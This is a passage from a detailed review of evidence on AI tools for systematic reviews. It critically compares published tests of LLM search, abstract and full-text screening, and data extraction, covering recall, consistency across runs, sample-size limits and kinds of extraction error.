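*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reports a much higher mean search recall of 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews. It came out in November 2026 at ISPOR Europe, a health-economics conference. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer. The abstract does not name the tool, but Elicit published the same result for its own search in May 2026, so the company was testing a product it sells.

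The researchers used each review's title as the query for a semantic search, which ranks papers by closeness in meaning instead of matching exact words. They then counted how many of the review's included studies came back. They tested the later steps on smaller sets of reviews:

| Step | Material | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract screening | 6,093 papers from 108 reviews | 96.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% | 93.2% |
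| Full-text screening | 377 papers from 74 reviews | 99.5% | 70.1% | 81.2% | 86.7% |
| Data extraction | 319 tasks from 28 reviews | not given | not given | not given | 95.6% |

The 70.1% precision in abstract screening would be lower in a typical search. About 15% of the abstracts in the test were relevant. If only 1% were, as in the earlier acupuncture example, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 12%. The extraction test covered methods, participants and interventions, but not the numerical outcomes used in a meta-analysis.

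If the losses at each step were independent, a review done this way would keep 0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995, or about 92%, of the relevant studies. The search would account for five of the roughly eight studies lost in every hundred.

### Why the recall figures are so far apart

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a review for a US health agency, found 18 studies of search tools. Median recall, the share of relevant studies found, was 17%, with a range of 0% to 97%. Newer models explain part of the spread. Elicit found only 3 of 17 studies (18%) in a 2023 test that Lau and Golder cite, and between 24% and 67% in their own four reviews when they calculated recall the same way. But the tests used different reviews, so the higher recall could be due to a better tool, easier questions, or both.

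The length of the list a search returns may matter as much as the model. Lau and Golder's version of Elicit returned 500 records. By July 2026, Elicit was returning a ranked list of 5,000 for *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, and it now advertises up to 40,000 papers per review. Tang and colleagues don't report the length of their lists or the precision of their search. Their reviews had between eight and nine target studies each, so if the lists were 5,000 records long, precision would be about 0.16%, and people or software would still have many records to screen.

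Gaps in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched, account for little of the tool's poor result in 2025. The index contained 76 of the 91 eligible studies missing from Elicit's lists, but Elicit did not rank them in the top 500. Coverage matters more for studies that appear only in subscription databases or trial registers. Elicit has since added keyword searches of PubMed and the register ClinicalTrials.gov. Tay warns that access could also get worse, because publishers have a commercial reason to close off the abstracts and full texts that these products depend on.

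The choice of target studies also affects the score. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals now give each article. Older and more obscure studies often lack one and are probably harder to find, so excluding them probably raises the 95% figure. The targets also came from published reviews, so a semantic search got no credit for eligible studies that the reviews' own database searches had missed. Finding such studies is one of the main strengths of AI search, and the score doesn't measure it.

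The 95% may well be a real improvement, since even the two Cochrane reviews in the 2025 test had a search recall of only 77% and 53%. But it does not yet justify dropping the librarian's search, because the developer helped run the test and outsiders cannot tell how many irrelevant records the search also returned. Elicit also acknowledges that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search, and now offers both.

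There is less evidence on agentic search tools, which use the results of one search to choose the next. In 2026, Tay presented a small study on whether Undermind and Consensus return the same papers when someone repeats a search, but described the results only as "interestingly wrong". The 2026 RAISE guidance, which Cochrane reproduces on its website, accepts Undermind, Elicit and Asta for exploring a topic but not for formal evidence retrieval.

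### Reading every record instead of filtering

Reviews of randomised trials often use a search filter that keeps only records likely to describe such trials. Cochrane's highly sensitive filter looks for words such as "randomised", so it also retrieves many papers that only mention trials. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could replace this filter by reading every title and abstract. The researchers took 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes". Two people who had not seen either method's results identified 210 of these records as reports of randomised trials.

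| | Records kept | Trial reports found | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane filter | 2,197 | 209 of 210 | 67.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,080 | 210 of 210 | 85.9% | 19.4% |

The filter missed one trial because its record used the abbreviation "RCT" instead of a word like "randomised". A difference of one trial is very weak evidence about which method has better recall. GPT-4o-mini's main advantage was that it halved the number of records left to read. At its March 2025 price of about $0.0005 per abstract, it could have read all 179,000 PubMed records from the month for about $90.

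Unlike a keyword filter, an LLM can give different answers about the same borderline abstract, and the researchers did not test how often that happens. The task was also fairly easy, because most abstracts of randomised trials state the design. Cochrane's older trial classifier, which is not an LLM, found 99.5% of 44,007 trials, and Adam gives a median recall of 98% across seven studies of tools that identify study designs. Deciding whether a trial tested the right treatment in the right patients is harder. The model also read only records that matched "diabetes", so the test could not show whether that keyword had missed relevant trials.

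## Errors in screening

A screener can exclude a relevant record, which lowers recall, or keep an irrelevant one, which lowers specificity. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the recall of LLMs screening alone ranged from under 40% to 100%. This range partly reflects differences between models, but much also depends on how strongly researchers told the model to keep doubtful records, how many records they gave it at once, and how clear the review's criteria were.

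### Trading one error for the other

Telling the model to keep more records is the simplest way to lose fewer relevant ones. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested several versions of one prompt, from a neutral description of the task to one with an "extreme" bias towards inclusion, on 800 abstracts from 23 Cochrane reviews, 271 of them relevant. Three human researchers screened the same abstracts. The table gives the prompt that the paper rates best for each model (all 2024 versions).

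| Screener | Bias towards inclusion | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | heavy | 100% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | extreme | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 87.1% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | heavy | 76.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | extreme | 60.5% | 97.5% |
| Three people, each alone | – | 72.0–77.5% | 95.5–96.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo found every relevant abstract but also kept about 61% of the irrelevant ones. The same prompt wording affects models to different degrees. With the "extreme" prompt, GPT-4o missed 9% of the relevant abstracts and GPT-4 Turbo missed 40%.

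Reviewers can also ask the model to score each record and then choose a cut-off. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, three small models from 2024 rated each record from 0 to 100. In a review of vitamins for COVID-19, with cut-offs of 25 and 50, the models kept 87.5% to 93.1% of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage. A cut-off of 75 raised specificity above 90% for all three models, but recall fell as low as 73.6%.

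The best cut-off for one review can be a poor choice for another. Gemma 2 9B's best cut-off was 75 in a review of vaccine literacy, 55 in one of antibiotic-resistant bacteria and 35 in the COVID-19 review. Sometimes no ordinary cut-off helps, as when Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly every record in the bacteria review a high score and so rejected only about 13% of the irrelevant ones at all three cut-offs. A team therefore has to screen some of its own records by hand to choose a sensible cut-off.

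Teams can also miss relevant studies by choosing a prompt for its F1 score, which does not prioritize recall. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four medical reviews published after the models' training cut-offs. The prompts averaged 83.6% recall and 36.6% specificity. Those with the best F1 scores had higher specificity (66.1%) but lower recall (72.2%).

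Newer models show the same trade-off between recall and precision. In *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash, given a prompt written to favour recall, found 94% to 100% of the relevant records in five public datasets of 1,038 to 5,628 records, with a precision of 2% to 15%. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a precision of 79% but a recall of only 72% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on reviews of seven pathogens. These figures cannot show which model screens better, because the researchers set up the models to favour different things and tested them on different reviews.

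### Which studies the models miss

In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues tested three models on five reviews from their university department in Bangkok. They told the models to reject a record only if its abstract clearly contradicted a criterion. For each review, they refined the prompt on five example studies, aiming for 100% recall, then tested it on the rest. The table shows how many of the studies in the final reviews each model kept at the abstract stage.

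| Review | Records | Relevant | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 3,055 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Preventing osteoporotic fractures | 572 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 36 |
| High- or moderate-intensity statins | 2,890 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Cost of heart-failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 56 |
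| All five | 10,819 | 181 | 179 (98.9%) | 176 (97.2%) | 148 (81.8%) |

Gemini kept 645 irrelevant records, Llama 850 and Qwen 229. Gemini would have left people 824 records to read, about 8% of the total. Qwen would have left fewer than half as many, but it missed 33 relevant studies.

The three models tended to miss different kinds of study. Gemini had trouble when it had to infer who the patients were, for instance when a paper said they took osteoporosis drugs but gave no diagnosis. Llama failed to recognise some emulated trials, which use existing health data to imitate a randomised trial. Qwen sometimes treated alternative criteria as if all were required, so it rejected studies that met one but not all. Llama also wrongly included a study of hernias in rodents because the results might be relevant to humans.

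These are very good results for Gemini and Llama, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the reviews well, and they left out 545 records because they could not get the full articles. In two of the five reviews, one person made the initial selection and senior colleagues then checked it, so some of the errors attributed to the models may be human errors. The models are also old now, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from February 2025.

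### Why some questions are harder

A criterion is easier for LLMs to apply when abstracts usually state the relevant fact, such as whether a trial was randomised. Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026), in *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract*, tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on a vaguer task, finding trials for a database that covers any treatment that is, or could become, part of physiotherapy practice. Even trained staff found this hard to judge. Two of them agreed on 90% of records, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48.

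Of the 10,793 records, 1,439 were relevant. ChatGPT found 88% of these and Copilot 87%, with precision of 44% and 48%. Each tool therefore missed more than 170 trials. Kwok and colleagues mention a false negative rate as low as about 1.6%, but this appears to be missed trials as a share of all records. As a share of relevant trials, the rate is about 12%.

The tools ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are no longer current, and had 4,000 already screened records as examples. In the first test, ChatGPT's recall fell to 63% and Copilot's to 1% when they had only 100 examples. Older machine-learning methods had higher accuracy and precision than the chatbots but took more preparation.

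Requiring records to meet every criterion makes wrong exclusions likely. In *Transforming literature screening*, Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025) had 18 LLMs judge each criterion separately and kept a record only if it met all of them. If a model judges each of five criteria correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a relevant study has only about an 86% chance of getting through.

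The paper reports that the models classified an average of 92% of records correctly in a physiotherapy review and 88% in a neurology review. Rejecting every record would have produced about as many correct decisions. In the physiotherapy review, only 181 of the 4,501 processed records were relevant, so rejecting them all would have produced 4,320 correct decisions, compared with the models' average of 4,294. In the neurology review, rejecting every record would have produced 1,537 correct decisions, compared with the models' average of 1,539.

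Delgado-Chaves and colleagues then trained a small classifier to weight each criterion. It found more of the relevant records but rejected fewer of the irrelevant ones. Accuracy in the physiotherapy review fell to 74%, though a reviewer might well prefer this result.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* traces disagreements between people and LLMs to similar problems, though in software engineering rather than medicine. The main causes were key terms with unclear boundaries, too much weight on individual keywords, and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. Clearer criteria would help with the first cause, and would help human screeners too.

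### When AI ranks the records

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked whether people could safely stop reading partway down an AI-ranked list. They repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts. They gave it each review's criteria and one included trial as an example. They decided in advance to call the ranking highly useful if every included study came in the top 500 or the top 15%.

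GPT-5 fell well short of this. The 15% of abstracts it ranked highest included 425 of the 535 main reports of included studies (79%) and 383 of the 588 supplementary reports, such as protocols and subgroup analyses (65%). It ranked one main report below 89% of all the abstracts and one supplementary report below 96%. The missing supplementary reports matter less, because a team that has found a trial's main report can look for its other papers. But Sung and colleagues could not explain why the other 110 main reports ranked so low.

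The researchers also tested ASReview, an open-source program that learns from a reviewer's decisions during screening. In ten of the reviews, with 80,298 abstracts in total, it presented 373 of 419 included reports (89%) within the first 500 abstracts of each review. They stopped there, so we don't know how many more abstracts a reviewer would have had to screen to find the other 46. A limit of 500 is also very strict for a large review, and the largest in the study had 39,132 abstracts.

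GPT-5 did much better in Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues' *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026). It decided whether to include or exclude each of 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment for heart attacks. When it received 100 records at a time, it found 97% of the 93 relevant ones, with a specificity of 98%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found practically all of them, with a specificity of 95%.

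The difference has several possible explanations. Making a yes-or-no decision on one abstract may be easier than ranking thousands. The stem-cell review had distinctive criteria, and most of its irrelevant records were easy to exclude. Earlier versions of the review had been public for years, so the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Sung and colleagues' test covered far more topics and is better evidence of what a team should expect from a ranking, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would perform on yes-or-no decisions.

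### Screening full articles

Wrongly excluding an article at the full-text stage is especially wasteful, because the team has already done the work of finding it. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (2026), Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues had GPT-5 and two people screen articles on three orthopaedic topics, and a senior researcher settled every disagreement.

| Topic | Articles | Relevant | Found by GPT-5 | Exact 95% interval for recall |
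|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder surgery in growing patients | 35 | 9 | 9 | 66.4–100% |
| Elbow fractures in children | 70 | 15 | 14 | 68.1–99.8% |
| Infection after ankle replacement | 146 | 15 | 14 | 68.1–99.8% |

GPT-5 kept only one article that it should have excluded. The two human screeners disagreed about seven articles, and GPT-5's decision matched the final one on all seven. It also found an eligible ankle study that both people had missed. This suggests that a third reader can be useful even when two people have already screened the articles.

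The recall figures are probably too high, though. GPT-5 had also screened the abstracts, so any study it had wrongly rejected then was not among the articles in this test. The researchers also assumed that GPT-5 and the people were right whenever they agreed. They ran the model only once on each topic.

When screening full articles, some models keep too many irrelevant studies, while others reject relevant ones. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* reports that a program built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, found 97.6% of relevant full articles but kept more than half of the irrelevant ones. For full articles, Looareesuwan and colleagues reversed their earlier rule and told the models to reject a study if any criterion was unclear. Gemini 2.0 Flash then found 83% to 100% of the relevant studies, depending on the review and the run.

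In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (March 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each screened the records for six meta-analyses, and Gemini 1.5 Pro settled their disagreements. Pooled recall rose from 73% after abstract screening to 87% after full-text screening, although the models did not recover any lost studies. The researchers had compared the abstract decisions with the 461 records that people kept at that stage, and only 113 of those were in the final reviews. Many of the models' apparent misses were therefore records that people later rejected too.

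The models missed 16 of the 113 studies. When the researchers reran five of the six meta-analyses without the missing studies, the pooled results were similar. Recall later rose to 98%, with rewritten prompts and a more generous rule under which the researchers ran each prompt three times and counted a study as found if any run kept it.

### The same prompt can give different answers

Run-to-run consistency matters because two runs can have the same recall but miss different studies. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) tested this in psychology rather than medicine, in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. Their scoping review, a type that maps research on a broad topic, covered how people interpret each other's gaze. Relevant studies are hard to identify because many papers use eye tracking without studying how people interpret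 gaze.

In one study, GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records on one day in March 2026 and again the next day with the same prompt, files and record order. The two runs found 82.6% and 82.9% of the 316 eligible records, but their decisions differed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones that only one run kept.

Running a model twice is much less useful than having two independent readers. Most of the mistakes were the same in both runs, and both missed the same 40 eligible records. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about nine of the same records. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall only to 87.3%.

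Recall also changed with the number of records in each request. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of eligible records when given files of about 100 records, but 66.8% when given all 1,131 at once. Gemini 3's recall fell from 77.2% to 66.1%. In Fagerberg and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini's recall dropped from 88% with 200 records per request to 48% with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% when given all 790 together. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest recall, 85%, with one record per request.

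With some models, users can remove the random variation by fixing the seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices, although this repeats the model's mistakes rather than correcting them. Looareesuwan and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen on their own computer with a fixed seed and got identical decisions in three runs. They could not do this with Gemini, which found between 39 and 41 of 44 relevant full articles on osteoporosis.

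Commercial products can also change. In Kwok and colleagues' first test, Copilot found 70% of the relevant physiotherapy trials. When they repeated the test two months later, its recall had risen to about ChatGPT's level. A product that a team checks at the start of a review may therefore perform differently by the end.

### Two people, a person with AI, or AI alone

Figalová and colleagues also compared different pairs of screeners. The lead reviewer screened all the records, and four trained students divided the same records among themselves. In each pair below, a record went forward if either screener kept it.

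| Screener or pair | Records kept, of 1,131 | Eligible records found, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 477 | 262 (82.9%) |
| Students | 509 | 260 (82.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 493 | 261 (82.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 641 | 265 (83.9%) |
| Lead reviewer and students | 647 | 310 (98.1%) |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 307 (97.2%) |
| Lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 762 | 310 (98.1%) |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 296 (93.7%) |

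GPT-5.4 did about as well as either human screener working alone. Each missed about one eligible record in six, so none would have been adequate as the only screener. When paired with the lead reviewer, GPT-5.4 was nearly as useful as the students were.

True recall is probably lower than the reported figures. The researchers looked for full articles only if the lead reviewer, the students, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 had kept the record, so the count misses any eligible study that all four rejected. The lead reviewer also made every final eligibility decision. This may favour the lead reviewer's own earlier choices and could partly explain why the students paired with GPT-5.4 did worse than the pairs that included the lead reviewer.

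*HUMAN, AI, OR BOTH?*, which Younan, Gao and colleagues presented at ISPOR Europe in November 2026, compared three ways of screening 4,252 records. After a person had adjudicated the results, recall was 64.8% for two people, 39.4% for AI alone and 14.3% for a person working with AI. Specificity was above 99% for all three.

Strangely, the hybrid did worse than AI alone. If a record had gone forward whenever either the person or the AI kept it, the hybrid should have found at least as many relevant records as either of them separately. Perhaps both had to keep a record for it to go forward, or perhaps the person relied too much on the AI's exclusions. The conference abstract does not describe how they worked together, name the model, or give the number of relevant records. The two people also missed about 35% of the relevant records, far more than pairs in the crowd trial, so either the review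 was unusually hard or the screening was unusually strict. The study is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows that adding AI to human screening does not always raise recall.

### How little a small review can prove

If a tool finds 19 of the 20 relevant studies in a review, its measured recall is 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A tool with a true recall of 75% would still find at least 19 of the 20 about 2.4% of the time, so the result does not comfortably rule out a recall that low.

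To show with one-sided 95% confidence that its recall exceeds 95%, a screening tool that misses nothing must be tested on at least 59 relevant studies. If its true recall were exactly 95%, the probability of finding 58 out of 58 would be 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, which is just above the 5% cutoff. For 59 out of 59, the probability is 4.8%. If the tool misses one study, it needs to find 92 of 93.

Few reviews include enough relevant studies to show that a screening tool's recall is above 95%. The 23 Cochrane reviews in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* had at most 31 relevant records each, and more than half had nine or fewer, so even a perfect score on any one of them would not have been enough. Vivekanantha and colleagues had hoped to show that GPT-5's recall was above 95%, but with only 9 to 15 relevant articles per topic, they could not have done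 so even if the model had made no mistakes.

In Looareesuwan and colleagues' test, only the heart-failure review was large enough. Gemini passed by finding all 68 relevant papers, while Llama found 67 and failed. When the five reviews are combined, Gemini passes easily with 179 of 181, and Llama still fails with 176. But combined results show only a tool's average performance. Llama's recall ranged from 90% to 100% across the five reviews, and its recall in the next review could fall outside that range.

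Repeating a test on the same records does not solve this problem. Fagerberg and colleagues report a recall of 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00, based on ten runs. That interval describes how much the runs differed. If the model found all 93 relevant records in a single run, the exact interval for its recall on similar records would be about 96% to 100%.

Small pilot tests have the same weakness. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, a 2026 review protocol, describes a plan to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10% of the records. To pass, each model must agree with the human reviewers on at least 90% of the sample, and the two models must agree with each other on at least 95%. If only three records in a sample of 300 were relevant, two models that rejected everything would pass, because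 they would agree with the reviewers on 99% of the records and with each other on all of them. The researchers will also measure recall but have not set a minimum for it.

### Does AI screen as well as people?

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* provides the strongest evidence that a model can screen more accurately than people, because it scored both in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher recall and slightly higher specificity than all three human researchers, so its higher recall did not come from keeping more irrelevant abstracts. GPT-4o had even higher recall but kept more irrelevant abstracts.

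This comparison calls for caution because the researchers chose each model's best prompt using the same 800 abstracts. The reviews also came out in 2023, so some models may have been trained on them. The people also had lower recall than lone volunteers in the crowd trial, though the topics were different. When the researchers ran the chosen prompts on all 119,695 records from the reviews' searches, recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, depending on the model.

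Figalová and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion with a newer model and a harder question, since GPT-5.4 matched each human screener. However, they found seven eligible records that were each kept by one human and missed in the other eight screening runs. This count is biased against some of the models because the researchers did not check the full articles for records that only the later runs kept.

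The best evidence against AI is the ranking test, which covered 25 medical reviews and more than 500 main reports. AI also did poorly in smaller tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant records in a hand-screened sample and Llama 4 Scout found 80%. The review concluded that neither model should exclude records without a human check.

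Together, the tests support the claim that a good LLM with a suitable prompt can screen about as well as one person, but they do not show that it can reliably replace two. Looareesuwan and colleagues' 98.9% for Gemini is higher than the roughly 97% that pairs of people achieved in the crowd trial, but the two figures come from different reviews, and no people screened alongside Gemini for comparison.

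Sung and colleagues conclude that people should still read every abstract, because an AI tool needs to rank all the eligible studies near the top of its list. This standard is stricter than the one reviewers meet now, since pairs of people also miss some studies. But GPT-5's ranking would fail even a more lenient standard, because a team that read only the top 15% of the list would have missed 21% of the main reports, about seven times the share that pairs of volunteers missed.

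## Errors in data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment

In a comparison within six reviews, people who checked an LLM's data extractions made slightly fewer errors than people who extracted data without one. Risk-of-bias judgements are harder to score because the experts who supply the correct answers often disagree with each other.

### Kinds of extraction error

Suppose the acupuncture trial reports nausea scores for both groups on day five. An extractor, human or machine, can make four kinds of mistake:

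- **Omitted:** the article gives the day-five scores in a table, and the extractor leaves them out.
- **Wrong:** the extractor records the day-three score as the day-five score, or enters the acupuncture group's result under sham acupuncture.
- **Invented:** the extractor records that six patients dropped out, though the article never mentions dropouts.
- **Misclassified:** the extractor copies the right number but gives it the wrong label, such as calling a standard error a standard deviation.

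Misclassification can seriously distort a meta-analysis, even though it may look like the most harmless error. If a trial has 64 patients in each group and a standard error of 0.4 for each, and the extractor enters 0.4 as the standard deviation, the software will calculate standard errors of 0.05, an eighth of the true value. With inverse-variance weights, the trial would then get 64 times the weight it should.

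Researchers therefore also grade errors by severity. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides for Cochrane, Gartlehner (2025) calls an error major if it could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. A minor error may or may not affect how people interpret the data. The slides describe an earlier test in which Claude made six errors in 160 items from ten trials. One was major (invented data for a treatment group), one was minor (a wrongly rounded standard deviation), and four were omissions.

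### The study within six reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI-assisted and human-only data extraction in six ongoing reviews. Claude extracted the data and a person checked its work in the AI-assisted method, while people did everything in the human-only method. The reviews included 63 studies, which yielded 9,341 data items. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which answer compared the two sets and checked the articles wherever they differed.

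The table combines the published results with the breakdown by error type and the times in Gartlehner's slides.

| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Omitted items | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Items assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented items | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
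| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Each study had 148 items on average, of which about 13 were wrong with AI and 16 without it. About four of the errors were major with either method. The confidence intervals for major errors overlap (2.2% to 2.8% with AI, 2.4% to 3.1% without), so the comparison does not show that AI reduced them. Omissions were the most common error with both methods. Human-only teams also recorded some values that were not in the articles, though slightly fewer than the AI-assisted teams did.

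The paper reports a precision of 99.2% with AI and 98.9% without. These figures look too high for methods that get about a tenth of items wrong, probably because only invented values counted against precision, while a number from the wrong group counted as a miss. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives 98.9% as the precision with AI, which better fits the larger share of invented items with AI, though the difference is tiny either way.

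The AI-assisted and human-only methods gave matching answers for only 77.2% of items, although each was about 90% accurate, because they mostly made errors on different items. Out of 100 items, the AI-assisted method gets nine wrong and the human-only method gets 11 wrong, so the answers differ on 20 items if none of these errors overlap. The remaining three or so disagreements must be cases where neither answer counted as an error, perhaps because one described the eligibility criteria in more detail. If both methods sometimes erred on the same item, there would be slightly more of these harmless differences.

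This also means that a team using both methods could find most of its errors by checking where the methods disagree, but would miss any error that both made in the same way. The study counted those shared errors as correct, so the true error rates for both methods are probably somewhat higher than reported.

The two-point difference in incorrect items is also less certain than it looks. The reported confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but someone who confuses two treatment groups may get a dozen items wrong at once. One review, on counselling to prevent cardiovascular disease, supplied 3,265 of the items from seven studies, so it strongly influences the totals. Deciding whether an error was major was also somewhat subjective.

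AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the AI-assisted method was slower, taking a median of 85 minutes compared with 60.

Even so, this is good evidence that a checked LLM draft can match ordinary human extraction. The test took place in real reviews and was funded by a US health agency and the research institute RTI International, not an AI company. But it used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which all date from 2023 or 2024. The results also depend on who wrote the prompts, and the slides recommend replacing the first human extractor only if someone on the team has prompting experience.

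The human-only error rate of 11% may also be lower than usual. According to the slides, earlier studies found error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person checked the work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted the data independently. Those studies may have counted errors differently, but AI might reduce errors more for a team that would otherwise rely on one person.

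### AI as a second extractor

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose replacing one of the two people who normally extract the data with an AI tool. One person and the tool would extract the same items separately, and a second person would look only at the differences. Unlike someone checking an AI draft, the first person would not see the AI's answer before giving their own.

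In July 2024, researchers tested Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 articles from three reviews. Two people had already extracted data from these articles. Each tool had to describe the study population, the study design and a variable for the review's primary outcome. The table shows the number of articles for which each tool found all the information it should have.

| | Elicit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 30 | 29 |
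| Population | 28 | 26 |
| Primary outcome variable | 22 | 21 |

Overall recall was 92% for Elicit and 89% for GPT-4o, but the researchers counted an answer as correct even if it lacked one data point. In four articles, they also did not penalise the tools for omitting values that people had read off graphs.

The paper reports seven "confabulations", four by Elicit and three by GPT-4o. Only five included a value that appeared nowhere in the source article. In the other two, one tool mislabeled a real value and the other did the right calculation with the wrong numbers. Six of the seven concerned the primary outcome, where an error is most likely to change a review's conclusions.

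An AI second extractor would be of little use if it made the same mistakes as the person. The two tools both made errors on four of the 90 items but gave the same wrong answer on only one, which is encouraging for teams that want to compare two AI tools. The comparison could not measure how often a person and an AI tool would make the same mistake, because the human answers were the reference standard.

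*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025) reported a similar result. GPT-4o's answers were completely correct or satisfactory for 447 items (92.4%) and completely false for 25 (5.2%). This met the target the researchers had set in advance for a second reviewer. False answers were more common when the article did not report the item.

That weakness matters less when the AI is a second extractor than when it writes the first draft. If the AI invents a dropout figure and the human extractor has written "not reported", the disagreement will prompt someone to look. Someone only checking the AI's draft would have to search the whole article to find out that the figure is not there.

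### Which items are easy and which are hard

Study design is usually the easiest item to extract, because it tends to appear in the title or abstract of a trial report. Results are harder, because a trial may report the same outcome at several times, for several groups and in several analyses, and the extractor has to find the one combination the review needs.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found a similar pattern in 20 randomised trials from a Swiss nursing database. They ran Elicit in August and September 2024 and compared its answers with summaries that one person had written and another had checked. Elicit gave at least as much correct information as the summary for:

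- study design in all 20 trials
- the number of participants in 12
- the outcomes measured in 12
- the treatments compared in 3
- the effects of the treatment in 1.

In the other 19 trials, Elicit's account of the effects was partly right but lacked important information. Only six of its 140 answers were wrong or different. The low scores for treatments and effects may exaggerate the problem, because Elicit may have chosen different details from the people who wrote the summaries. At the time, Elicit also could not read figures such as flowcharts, which often show how many patients remained in each group. The result for participant numbers is more surprising, but a request for "sample size" may be ambiguous because a trial can randomise, treat and analyse different numbers of patients.

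Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, compared accuracy on background facts and results more directly. In May and June 2024, they ran three models from that year on 36 studies from a Japanese sepsis guideline. The background items included study design, eligibility criteria and treatments, and the outcome items included deaths. The table shows the share of items without errors, averaged over three sessions.

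| | Background | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A background item counted as free of errors if it included about 80% of the information, but an outcome item needed exactly the right numbers. Most outcome errors were omissions. In the first session, Gemini left out 136 of the 208 outcome items and invented one. When the researchers told Gemini to review its answer and fix any problems, its average outcome score rose to 63.0%. The same instruction made little difference to any model's background scores.

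The models' outcome extractions were also less consistent across the three sessions: depending on the model, 45% to 66% of outcome answers were consistent, compared with 76% to 91% of background answers. A team that has checked the outcome data from one run therefore cannot assume that a second run will have the same errors.

Oami and colleagues also checked whether the models did better on open-access articles, which are more likely to have been in their training data. They found no consistent advantage. GPT-4o and Claude had slightly higher outcome scores on paywalled articles, and Gemini had a higher score on open-access ones.

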